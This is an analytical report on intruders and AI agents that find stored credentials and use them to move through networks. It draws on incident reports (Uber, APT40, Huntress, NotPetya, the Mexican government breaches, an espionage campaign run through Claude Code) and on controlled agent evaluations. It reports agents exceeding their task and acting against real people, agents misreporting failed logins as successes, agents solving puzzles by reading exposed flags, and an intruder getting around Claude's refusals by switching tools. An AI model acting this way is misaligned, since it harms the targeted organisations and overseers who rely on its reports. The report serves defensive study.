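The accounts of the script may all go back to the intruder's own boast. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, lists privileged credentials in a PowerShell script on a misconfigured share among its examples. Its source for this is CyberArk's *Unpacking the Uber Breach*, an article by a company that sells a rival to Thycotic. CyberArk relied on its own analysts and on available reports,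 and wrote that the intruder "reportedly" used the credentials. The script story does fit Uber's statement that the intruder's permissions grew after the first login, and the panel found similar lapses at other victims, including administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and Amazon keys in Slack.

Four days after the incident became public, Uber had found no sign that the intruder had reached the systems that run its apps, its users' accounts or its databases of card numbers and trips. The intruder had downloaded some Slack messages and got information from a tool for managing invoices. They had also opened the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws to Uber, though Uber had already fixed the flaws reported there.

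A London jury later found that a teenage member of Lapsus$ had carried out the attack, which prosecutors said caused nearly $3 million in damage (Insurance Journal, 2023). He was unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts charged (Court of Appeal, *Arion Kurtaj v R*, 2025).

Uber doesn't say how long the intruder went undetected after the contractor's approval. It credits its monitoring with a quick response, but the intruder also made detection easy by posting a message in a company-wide Slack channel and changing a setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image.

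Giving the script an account that could fetch only the password it needed would have done the most to break the attack chain. A login method that nobody can approve remotely, such as a physical security key, would have stopped this intruder earlier, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends such methods. But a security key would not have stopped a person or program already using the contractor's account from opening any folder the contractor could open.

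### Two Australian networks, 2022

The *APT40 Advisory*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in July 2024 with agencies from seven other countries, describes two intrusions by APT40, a group also known as Leviathan. The agencies judge that the group works for China's Ministry of State Security.

In July 2022 the group exploited a weakness in the first organisation's custom web application and installed a web shell on the server. The server was in the demilitarised zone, the part of the network that accepts connections from the internet and is separated from the internal network by firewalls. The group looked for a way to gain higher privileges on the server, apparently failed, and turned to the machines around it.

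The group tried a service account's credentials, which it had probably found inside programs it could open from its position in the network. Its connections with that account were still failing in August, and the advisory doesn't explain why. The group then used a different compromised account to open shared folders on several Windows machines in the demilitarised zone and copy data from them. The advisory doesn't say how the group got the second account's password. When the group tried the same thing on the internal network, firewalls blocked it.

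ATT&CK does not mention this failure. MITRE ATT&CK's *Leviathan Australian Intrusions* correctly records that the group gathered credentials embedded in programs, and that it used service accounts "for actions". A reader who counted procedure examples would give this one the same weight as the private keys that Rocke used to spread its mining software. Leviathan also took passwords from files about the organisation's building management system, which typically runs heating and ventilation, but neither MITRE nor the Australian agency reports whether those passwords gave access to anything.

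The intrusion lasted from July to September. In mid-August the Australian Signals Directorate warned the organisation that a device linked to the group had been in contact with its network. The organisation blocked that device in September and began repairs in October. By then the group had seen large amounts of sensitive data and copied privileged credentials, along with information about the network that could have helped it return.

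Fixing the web application would have kept the group out. Once the group was inside, the most useful single change would have been to block file-sharing connections between machines in the demilitarised zone that didn't need them. The internal network's firewalls did this, and the agency believes that more such barriers could have reduced how much data the group took.

The second intrusion began in April 2022 on three identical servers that shared the work of logging in another organisation's remote staff. The group probably got in through publicly known flaws. It appears to have altered the login process so that the server wrote usernames and passwords to a file. It collected several hundred genuine pairs this way, together with second-factor codes. It also captured tokens that open virtual desktops, which run on a company's servers and appear on an employee's screen.

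A login server has to receive a password to check it, so whoever controls the server can collect passwords as they arrive. The group could therefore get these passwords even though nobody had left them in a file. The tokens may have been more valuable than the one-time codes because, like stolen session cookies, they bypass the second factor. The agency thinks the group could have used the tokens to open or take over desktop sessions, possibly as an administrator.

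The server hadn't logged enough to confirm whether the group did so. Investigators found a login event that linked a user to a known malicious address, and unexplained traffic from such addresses through the gateways to the virtual desktops. They also found a script that the group had changed to copy data from an internal database, and concluded that the group probably had access to that data. The organisation shut down two of the three servers soon after the break-in, but the group continued its activity through the third into May.

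Patching the login server sooner would have broken this chain. The agency recommends patching internet-facing systems within 48 hours, but even that might not have been quick enough. One of the likely flaws became widely known around the time of the break-in, and the agency expects the group to exploit new flaws within hours or days.

### Recovery codes on an engineer's desktop, 2025

Huntress's *Plain Text Passwords* describes a 2025 intrusion at a customer of the firm. Criminals got in through the customer's SonicWall VPN, a device that lets staff connect to the internal network from elsewhere. They planned to run Akira, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. The VPN probably gave the criminals' own machines internal addresses, which made the criminals look like trusted users. Those machines ran none of Huntress's monitoring software.

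The criminals obtained administrator accounts, though Huntress doesn't explain how. They used one of the domain's central servers to search other computers' disks over the network. They opened a text file of recovery codes on a security engineer's desktop. The codes were for Huntress's web console, where customers manage their protection.

Many services issue recovery codes so that a user who loses their phone can still log in. People save the codes somewhere other than the phone so that they don't lose both, and a file on the desktop is easy to find in an emergency. An intruder can find it just as easily, particularly if the file name includes the words "recovery codes", as this one did.

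A recovery code normally replaces the second factor but not the password. Huntress says the intruder used "compromised credentials" as well as the codes, but doesn't say where those credentials came from. The text file therefore probably gave the intruder the codes but not the password.

Huntress's analysts had already seen administrator accounts deleting Windows' backup copies of files, a common step before encryption, and had cut many machines off from the network. The intruder logged in to the console as the engineer and began to undo this work, closing incident reports, ordering the release of isolated machines and removing Huntress's software. The analysts thought it odd that an engineer would mark reports as resolved during an attack, so they asked the customer, who confirmed that the engineer hadn't done it.

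Akira encrypted a workstation, but the isolation prevented it from encrypting the whole network. Huntress gives no times, so it isn't clear how long the intruder had access to the console or how soon they used the codes after finding them.

Huntress recommends keeping recovery codes in an encrypted password manager. That would probably have kept the intruder out of the console, although it wouldn't have stopped the original attack. A determined intruder with administrator rights might still have recorded the engineer's master password. The console would be safer if it also required a second person to approve removing protection from an isolated machine, because one stolen login would then not be enough to remove it.

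Huntress uses the story to advertise its products. But the intruder's entry into Huntress's own console is unflattering to the company, and Huntress could check the logins and commands in its own records. Its account of what happened in the console is therefore better evidence than its account of how the criminals became administrators.

### NotPetya, a program that spread by itself

In these four cases a person decided what to open and what to try. NotPetya, the destructive malware of June 2017, automated the cycle of stealing credentials and logging in with them. It also spread through flaws in Windows, so it is hard to say how much of the damage depended on stolen logins.

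The NotPetya attackers gained their foothold through a software update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use to send tax information to the government. According to Lawfare, the attackers rerouted traffic from computers trying to update the program to a server they controlled in France, and the malware spread from those computers to connected networks. NotPetya imitated Petya, an earlier program that encrypted files for ransom, but even NotPetya's own makers couldn't restore the files it encrypted.

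The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against six Russians over this and other attacks, which cost three victims alone nearly a billion dollars. According to the indictment, NotPetya had hundreds of victims around the world. The malware affected two hospitals and 78 other medical facilities at one of them, Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Heritage Valley lost access to patient histories and laboratory records for about a week.

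Removing a single password from a file wouldn't have stopped NotPetya's spread, because the spread didn't depend on any one password. Blocking unnecessary connections between computers would have done more, because it works against both stolen logins and software flaws. An AI agent would have an advantage over a fixed program like NotPetya in cases like Uber's, where somebody has to read a script and recognise what the password in it is for.

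### Reading alone, and reading with help

The four intruders needed different kinds of access before they could obtain the credentials.

| Intrusion | Way in | Access needed to obtain the credential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Bought password, and a contractor who approved the login | Apparently an employee's or contractor's account | Opened the password store, according to the intruder |
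| First Australian network | Weakness in a web application | Limited rights on a web server | Login failed |
| Second Australian network | Flaws in a login server | Control of that server | Genuine passwords, uncertain use |
| Huntress customer | VPN | Administrator rights | Opened the security console, together with other credentials |

Each of these people first had to deceive someone, exploit a flaw or get through a VPN before reading any files inside the network. An AI agent doesn't have to break in, because an employee starts it inside the network under a working account. At Uber, getting in was the hardest part for the intruder, but an agent helping the contractor would already have had access. If the contractor's account could open the shared folder, the agent could have read the script on its first day.

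The starting point also matters in the Huntress case. The intruder needed administrator rights to see the engineer's desktop from another machine. An agent that the engineer had asked to tidy the desktop would have needed no special rights, since the file belonged to the engineer. An agent with only read access could not have done what the group did in the second Australian case, because the passwords weren't in a file until the group altered a login server to write them there.

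The cases give mixed support to the prediction that narrow permissions and second factors will stop an intrusion from spreading. Firewalls kept APT40 out of the first organisation's internal network, although it had a working account. Second factors were less effective. Uber's contractor approved a login that somebody else had started, the second Australian organisation's server exposed codes and tokens to APT40, and the Huntress customer's engineer had saved recovery codes that bypass the second factor in a text file. A security key would reliably have fixed only the first of these weaknesses. A token stolen after login would still work, as would a recovery code if the service accepted it in place of the key.

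In the graph model, a saved recovery code can serve as the second factor that a found password needs, so owners who search their files for passwords should also search for recovery codes.

### Intrusions that leave no case report

People discovered these four intrusions for reasons that had little to do with the found credentials. Uber's intruder announced the break-in on Slack. Huntress's analysts saw somebody deleting backups. The Australian Signals Directorate alerted both Australian organisations, in the first case because it recognised a device the group used. An intruder who quietly used a found password might have given none of these signs.

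Failed attempts are missing too. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ didn't succeed in every attack, and that organisations with several layers of mature defences resisted best. In one failure it describes, Lapsus$ targeted a phone company and tried to take over mobile accounts linked to staff of the FBI and the US Department of Defense, but extra protection on those accounts stopped it. This came to light by luck, when a journalist saw screenshots that members had shared in private chats. An intruder who tries an expired password and gives up seldom leaves such evidence, so published cases make found credentials look more reliable than they are.

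Victims and investigators also choose what to publish. Some Lapsus$ victims declined to take part in the Board's review, and the Board says companies chronically under-report incidents. The Australian agency chose cases where the victims had already repaired the damage, and removed details that could identify them. These precautions are sensible, but they favour older cases and victims who cooperated.

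The single changes may have been less decisive than they look in hindsight. Investigators know which route an intruder took, but not what the intruder would have tried if it had been blocked. APT40 switched to another account when the service account failed. Uber's intruder might have found a second script. The Huntress customer's attackers already had administrator rights when they opened the text file.

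The reports are least informative about timing. The Australian accounts give dates only by month, and neither Uber nor Huntress reports how many minutes or hours passed between reading a secret and logging in with it. The reports therefore can't be used to compare an AI agent's speed with a human's.

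## Controlled tests of AI agents on simulated and real networks

Case reports rarely show how an intruder found a password or how many other files they opened first. In a controlled test, researchers can place the secrets themselves and record everything an agent does. To use a credential it finds, an agent has to notice it, work out what it gives access to, and use it on the right machine. Most published tests report only whether the agent reached a final target, so the evidence on these steps comes mainly from details of individual runs.

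### Early tests on simulated networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of AI agents on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. In 30 of the networks, the agent had to gain full control of certain machines, and in the other ten it had to steal particular files. It had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. Nobody defended the networks, and their weaknesses were known software flaws and common mistakes such as passwords stored in plain text.

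When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own commands, it reached at least one target in three of the 40 networks. Software called Incalmo instead let the model choose broad steps, such as scanning a network or searching a machine, and used conventional programs to carry them out. With Incalmo, the model reached at least one target in 37 networks, and in 28 it succeeded on all five attempts.

One network imitated the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, where intruders found plain-text logins on a web server and used them to reach databases. Sonnet 4 took over a web server and decided to search it. A fixed program, rather than the model, then looked through the usual folders and found logins for other machines. Sonnet 4 recognized what the logins were for and used them to copy data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

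Singer and colleagues also had an older model, Sonnet 3.5, carry out the steps as well as choose them. It failed in all three networks they tried. When it replaced one program at a time, it showed promise at scanning, moving between machines, gaining privileges and copying data out. They reported no such promise for the one remaining kind of step, searching a machine for information, including credentials.

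Without Incalmo, 47 to 90 per cent of the models' actions were irrelevant to the goal, judged against solutions the researchers had written in advance. These included searches for misconfigured files, which might have helped on a real network full of forgotten scripts.

### Tests on Windows domains

Later tests focused on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave five models two tasks on an isolated Windows network. In the first, the agent controlled a machine where an administrator had an open session. It had to take the administrator's password hash from memory and use it to read a protected file on another machine. In the second, it had to find an administrator's locked archive, guess its password from a word list, and then use the same password to log in.

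An expert's step-by-step plan helped a great deal on the first task. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps in 17 to 33 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro completed three steps and got stuck taking the hash, and DeepSeek V3.2 completed only one.

Even with a plan, no model completed more than six of the second task's ten steps. The two Claude models completed six, GPT-5.1 five and Gemini four. The fourth step was recovering the archive's password, and the fifth was logging in with it. If the models completed the steps in order, Gemini recovered the right password but failed to log in with it. The plan already included reusing the password, so Gemini's failure was in carrying out that step.

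The agents did less well when they had to plan for themselves. In more than three hours on the first task, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 20 steps in its own plan but failed 15 times to get the administrator's credentials. Opus 4.5, also working from its own plan, completed 19 of 20 steps. It missed only the step of getting the administrator's credentials, partly because a download link for a tool no longer worked, but it read the protected file by another route.

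Mamun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and repeated mistakes in handling credentials. They report each model's best run out of several, so a typical run would have gone worse. Scores from the self-planned runs are also hard to compare, because each model set its own number of steps. The model that planned an attack also judged whether each step had worked, although the researchers checked those judgments by hand for the runs with an expert's plan.

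Newer models still benefited from helper software. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on a practice network with five machines and three domains. Each model started with an ordinary employee's login and had three runs of up to eight hours.

With the helper software, the models covered 96 to 100 per cent of the attack techniques in the test. Three versions of Claude Opus also ran without it and covered 21 to 54 per cent. Running without the software produced 3.2 times as many false findings. With the software, Opus 4.8 took control of all three domains in 134 minutes.

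Much of the credential handling was built into the software. It supplied 22 specialised agents, one of which searched shared folders for sensitive data, and seven ready-made attack sequences. It also counted a password as recovered only after someone had logged in with it, whereas a model working alone might report success because a program's output looked right.

The designers of the practice network deliberately filled it with weaknesses, including reused passwords. The network is also publicly available, so the models may have seen descriptions of it in training. Covering nearly every technique on such a network shows that an agent can work through a known list thoroughly, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would spot an unexpected password in an old handover note.

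### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known is The Last Ones, a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the route includes stealing credentials and moving between machines, and that the agents used standard security-testing tools and a fairly simple control program.

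Agents could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution of the range, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results for a newer version of the same model. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, for the first time.

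| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
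| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The best of those models solved the range in seven of ten runs. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and its developer planned to let anyone download the model.

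Failed runs stopped at different points. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that progress curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long task. The stall at step 11 is therefore not evidence about credentials in particular.

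The complete solutions are more informative because the intended route requires stolen credentials. An agent that finished probably obtained some and used them on the right machines. This isn't certain, since Opus 4.5 reached its target in the Windows test without the credentials it was supposed to need.

Zero Energy is a harder range that AISI built with SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route. It imitates a firm doing sensitive research, with separate groups of domains for office work, administration and research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the agents started with a network connection but no login. They had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account.

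The medians per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

These are the strongest results so far for AI agents attacking a network, but they are less informative about discovered credentials than The Last Ones is. According to Zorz, Zero Energy has no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an old company network. The agents presumably had few forgotten scripts or shared password lists to read. They got in through technical research, which is much harder than copying a password out of a settings file. The same models would probably find it easier to get into a company network with twenty years of clutter.

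AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, the Windows feature that isolates secrets in memory, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the network's router let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones and skip the machines they should have had to take over first. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

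Real networks contain secrets that researchers did not plant. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the computer science networks of a large American university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten professional testers and several AI agents had permission to look for weaknesses, using an account with a student's access rights. The professionals could do up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran each of two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, once for 16 hours, but counted only the first ten.

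The stronger version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11. The weaker version, which used only GPT-5, had six valid findings out of 11 and beat half the professionals. Incalmo, which had done so well on simulated networks, got stuck while mapping this one and reported nothing. Lin and colleagues blame the rigid way it divides up work.

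The full list of findings gives some idea of how the agents handled credentials. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into equipment that still had its default password, which doesn't require searching files. The stronger version also reported a directory of accounts that anyone could read, along with an exposed credential, and the judges accepted this as a critical finding. That version could therefore notice a secret on a real network.

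ARTEMIS was less convincing about where credentials worked. The judges rejected its claim that the same credentials opened several of the department's systems, though they accepted a similar claim from a professional. The weaker version of ARTEMIS also reported that a login had succeeded when it had failed. The server had sent the agent back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed, but the agent took the reply as a sign of success.

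One professional found a password in a public shared folder, a finding the judges scored as harder to detect than any other in the study. The weaker version of ARTEMIS reported 14 shared folders that anyone could read, but no password in them. They may have been different folders, so this doesn't prove that the agent overlooked the password. But it is consistent with the researchers' observation that the best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

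That habit may partly reflect the task. Participants had to submit individual weaknesses, so an agent that reported an open folder had already earned its points. An agent told to reach a particular database would have had more reason to read the folder's contents. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Each version was also run only once, so luck could have changed the ranking.

### From reading a secret to logging in

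A final score doesn't always show how an agent got its result. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined the full records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 security puzzles, in which the agent had to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The records showed a real attack behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags, depending on the set of puzzles. In other cases the agent had, for example, read an exposed flag or produced the flag in its reasoning without any attack.

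An agent that solves an attack puzzle by reading an exposed flag has bypassed the skill being tested, but it has used the ability that matters for judging how useful read access is. A score that combines such solutions with those that required an attack could overstate how well the agent attacks software and hide how much it gains by reading.

Milner and colleagues also tried to identify the shortcuts without going through each record, using a simple search for telling commands. The search flagged 28.2 per cent of the genuine solutions and 29.0 per cent of the unsupported ones, so it was nearly useless. The same command can be part of genuine analysis or can reveal the answer by luck, depending on what came before it and what it returned. The study used puzzles rather than networks, but the same difficulty applies to passwords. Counting the files an agent opened or the logins it made can't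 establish that it found a particular password in one place and used it in another, so somebody has to trace the password through the record.

Mamun and colleagues have published the complete logs of their two Windows tasks, which others could use to distinguish an agent that never saw a credential from one that saw it but didn't realise what it gave access to. The first agent needs to search better, while the second needs better judgement about the network.

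RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack on the same system. This single observation suggests that an agent can recognise a way in that it didn't create. An incomplete clean-up after a break-in could therefore help a later agent as well as a later human intruder.

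### What the agents had permission to do

In all these tests, people told the agents to attack. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra refuse such work. The results therefore measure ability, and are weak evidence of whether a coding agent that finds a password while fixing a program would try it.

The software around a model can affect whether an agent attempts a task as well as how skillfully it does it. On the university network, Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS carried it out using some of the same models. Testing a model on its own may therefore poorly predict what it will do inside another company's product.

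The agents' initial access also matters. On the practice network and at the university, they began with a working account, as an office agent does, but in Zero Energy they first had to obtain a login.

Weak defences made most of the tests easier than a real intrusion. In The Last Ones, an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms, so it can try one password after another on every machine. The university had real defences, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. RAND calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI plans to add such defenders to its ranges.

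Success at a task also doesn't show that an agent stayed within its permission, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers. Lin and colleagues had someone watch every session on the university network, ready to stop it, and saw no agent leave the permitted area. But AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that, during a test, agents with internet access went beyond what their task allowed and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

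## Intrusions in which people directed AI agents

Spies and thieves have also used AI agents to attack organisations that had not agreed to be tested. A person chose the targets, and an agent did much of the work of searching for credentials and trying them. In several cases investigators recovered the agent's records, which show more than most accounts of human intrusions about what happened between reading a credential and using it.

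### Nine Mexican government bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder broke into at least nine federal, state and municipal organisations in Mexico. The security firm Gambit Security reconstructed the intrusions from material it recovered from the intruder's servers. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, lists 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry. Some of the smaller thefts involved more sensitive data, such as the records of 17,000 domestic violence victims in the state of Jalisco. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes.

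The tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reports, according to SC Media. But Gambit's account has some outside support. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes an exposed server where the firm found the intruder's conversations with an AI agent about break-ins at six Mexican government bodies in nine days. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also investigated and banned the accounts involved. Neither of these confirms the number of stolen records, which comes from Gambit's analysis. The number of intruders is also unclear. Check Point reports that Gambit found one person was responsible, while Live Science reports that Gambit found a small group was.

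### How the intruder divided the work

The intruder gave Claude Code 1,088 prompts, and the agent ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. Claude Code generated around three-quarters of the commands that ran on victims' systems. A separate program collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, including credentials and remote-login keys, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports analyzing it. In Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, a Gambit executive says the AI's reports specified which internal machines the operator should attack next and which credentials to use.

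The security testers at CovertSwarm objected that suggesting which credentials to try is very different from finding them, and that Gambit's wording blurred the two. They thought the intruder probably already had the credentials, or that Claude had made plausible guesses.

According to Trend Micro's reading of the conversations, the intruder had Claude read configuration files and application code on servers it had already reached, collect remote-login keys, and search databases for tables of credentials. The intruder then had Claude try previously collected credentials against a domain's login server. It is much less clear how many of those credentials worked. MITRE's entry for the campaign under Unsecured Credentials records only that the intruder had Claude Code attempt a search.

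The intruder needed software flaws as well as found credentials, and used the flaws to get into public-facing servers. Gambit counted 20 exploits written for 20 known flaws. Claude also tried to use flaws to gain higher privileges. The campaign is therefore weak evidence for the prediction that leftover credentials will matter more than flaws, although it does show an agent using both.

The intruder watched Claude closely, interrupting and correcting it when it went in the wrong direction. Claude frequently refused requests that named a government target, and according to Security Affairs the intruder turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped helping. The refusals didn't hold for long. In the attack on the tax authority, the intruder gained control of a live server about 40 minutes after Claude first refused. Good security settings were more effective than refusals. Trend Micro saw some attacks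 fail because the agent couldn't find a workable route to another machine.

### The water utility in Monterrey

One of the nine victims was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, reconstructs this intrusion from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. In January 2026 the intruder got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the industrial systems, and identified it as a valuable target. The intruder had previously shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it.

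The server's web page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists that combined default passwords with ones specific to the utility, and tried them in a large automated attack. None worked, and Dragos found no other sign that the intruder had reached the industrial systems.

"Specific to the utility" could include passwords from its own files as well as guesses based on its name, so this was at most partly a test of discovered credentials. It does show an agent noticing that an obscure server led towards the water system and then finding its likely default password.

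SOCRadar credits the utility's patching, maintenance and careful handling of credentials for limiting the attack. That is a little generous, since the intruder took thousands of procurement and bidding records, and Dragos calls the compromise of the office network significant. A login page with one password held because the password wasn't on Claude's lists, which included defaults. A copy of that password in a readable script might have been enough to get through.

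Claude also wrote the main program that the intruder used inside the network. It grew to 17,000 lines, with modules for collecting credentials and automating lateral movement, and Claude revised it when something failed. NotPetya automated the same cycle in 2017 but couldn't rewrite itself for each victim. Dragos warns against exaggeration, however, because it found no new industrial attack methods, only well-known techniques that the intruder could apply much faster.

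### Similar methods in Brazil and Mexico

In April 2026 Trend Micro identified a second campaign, against financial organisations in Brazil. The agent took passwords from application configuration files and tried them on other machines. The intruders also used stolen hashes and remote-login credentials to install hidden access programs, so in this case stolen credentials clearly gave access to other systems. Trend Micro didn't have the intruders' conversations with the agent, so it inferred the agent's involvement from scripts that included explanations of the reasoning behind them. It couldn't identify the AI model.

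Unit 42's evidence of AI use was even less direct for an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation. The intruders repeatedly failed to copy the files that hold Windows password hashes before finding a workaround. Unit 42 believes an AI model wrote it, partly because the scripts came in a numbered series of corrections and partly because the intruders' server hosted a chat interface for AI models. That is plausible, although people also number successive attempts at a script.

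### Claude Code in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is more informative about who decided to use a found credential. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

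People chose the targets and made a few important decisions: when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use collected credentials for lateral movement, and what data to take. Once it had approval, Claude extracted authentication certificates from configuration files and tested credentials on databases, internal APIs and logging systems. It worked out for itself which systems each credential opened and what access it gave.

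In one example, Claude logged in to a database with a collected credential, copied password hashes, picked out the most powerful accounts and created a new account for later use. It worked for two to six hours. The human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

The approvals probably covered whole stages of the attack rather than individual logins. At its busiest, Claude performed several operations a second, too fast for a person to check each one. According to another passage in the report, people in this phase only reviewed the collected credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. A rule that a person must approve the use of credentials may therefore do little to restrict an agent if one approval lets it try every credential on every system.

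Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. In the university test described earlier, an agent similarly reported a failed login as a success. Both cases involved models from 2025, and newer ones may be more reliable.

Anthropic could see what Claude did but not what other tools the group used. It estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and didn't report how many credentials Claude found or how many worked. MITRE's entry lists the certificates under Credentials In Files and their use under Valid Accounts, but it follows Anthropic's account closely, so it isn't independent confirmation.

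### From a notebook server to a database

The best record of one credential leading to another comes from an intrusion on 10 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the cloud-security firm Sysdig recorded the commands. The attacker got in through a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python programs in a web browser, and started looking for credentials 30 seconds later. The rest of the attack went like this:

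| What the attacker reached | Credential obtained there | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo server | Keys for Amazon's cloud | A store of secrets |
| Store of secrets | Private key for remote login | A gateway to the internal network |
| Gateway server | Database password in a file | An internal database |

The attacker then copied the database's contents, including a table of credentials. Only the first step needed a software flaw.

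The login key's owner had stored it in a service designed to keep secrets safe, not in a file, but a cloud key on the marimo server gave access to that service. Uber's intruder described a similar weakness, in which a password in a script gave access to the company's password store. Limiting the cloud key to the secrets that the marimo server needed would probably have ended the attack there.

Clark reports that the attack took less than an hour, but the timeline in the same article runs for almost 69 minutes. The attacker waited 48 minutes after the session on the marimo server ended before first using a cloud key, then copied the database less than six minutes later. The work on the gateway and the database took 113 seconds. A company could have stopped the attack by changing its cloud keys during the pause, but only if it had noticed the theft.

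Sysdig didn't have the attacker's prompts, so Clark inferred from the commands that an AI agent was involved. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". The commands put markers between their results, as if for another program to read, and arrived from six internet addresses in quick succession. The attacker also used values from one result in the next command. Clark accepts that a careful human programmer might produce any one of the formatting signs, but argues that together they point to an agent.

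The attacker could have read the table name "credential" in the list of tables requested eight seconds earlier. Clark thinks the attacker guessed the name, because nothing on the gateway revealed which application the database belonged to, but this argument is weaker than Clark's others. Reading the name would still fit an agent that reads each result before choosing its next step, so this doesn't undermine the overall conclusion much.

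Without the prompts, it is impossible to tell what the person did. Somebody may have read through the stolen keys during the 48-minute pause and told the agent which to use, or the agent may have decided by itself. The commands show that the person or agent choosing them could find a password and use it on the right machine within seconds.

### Hundreds of agents against print servers

In a campaign reported in September 2026, an attacker used hundreds of agents at once against PaperCut, a print management program. According to the security firm GreyNoise, the attacker first built a practice network with PaperCut and a Windows domain, and worked on the attack there until it could take over the server and collect credentials. The agents then compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. They ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model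 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so OpenAI probably had no record of the prompts and no account to ban.

The attacker took over the first real server less than four hours after starting work in an empty folder, and gained control of a victim's domain about two hours later. At one American high school, going from first access to domain control took seven minutes.

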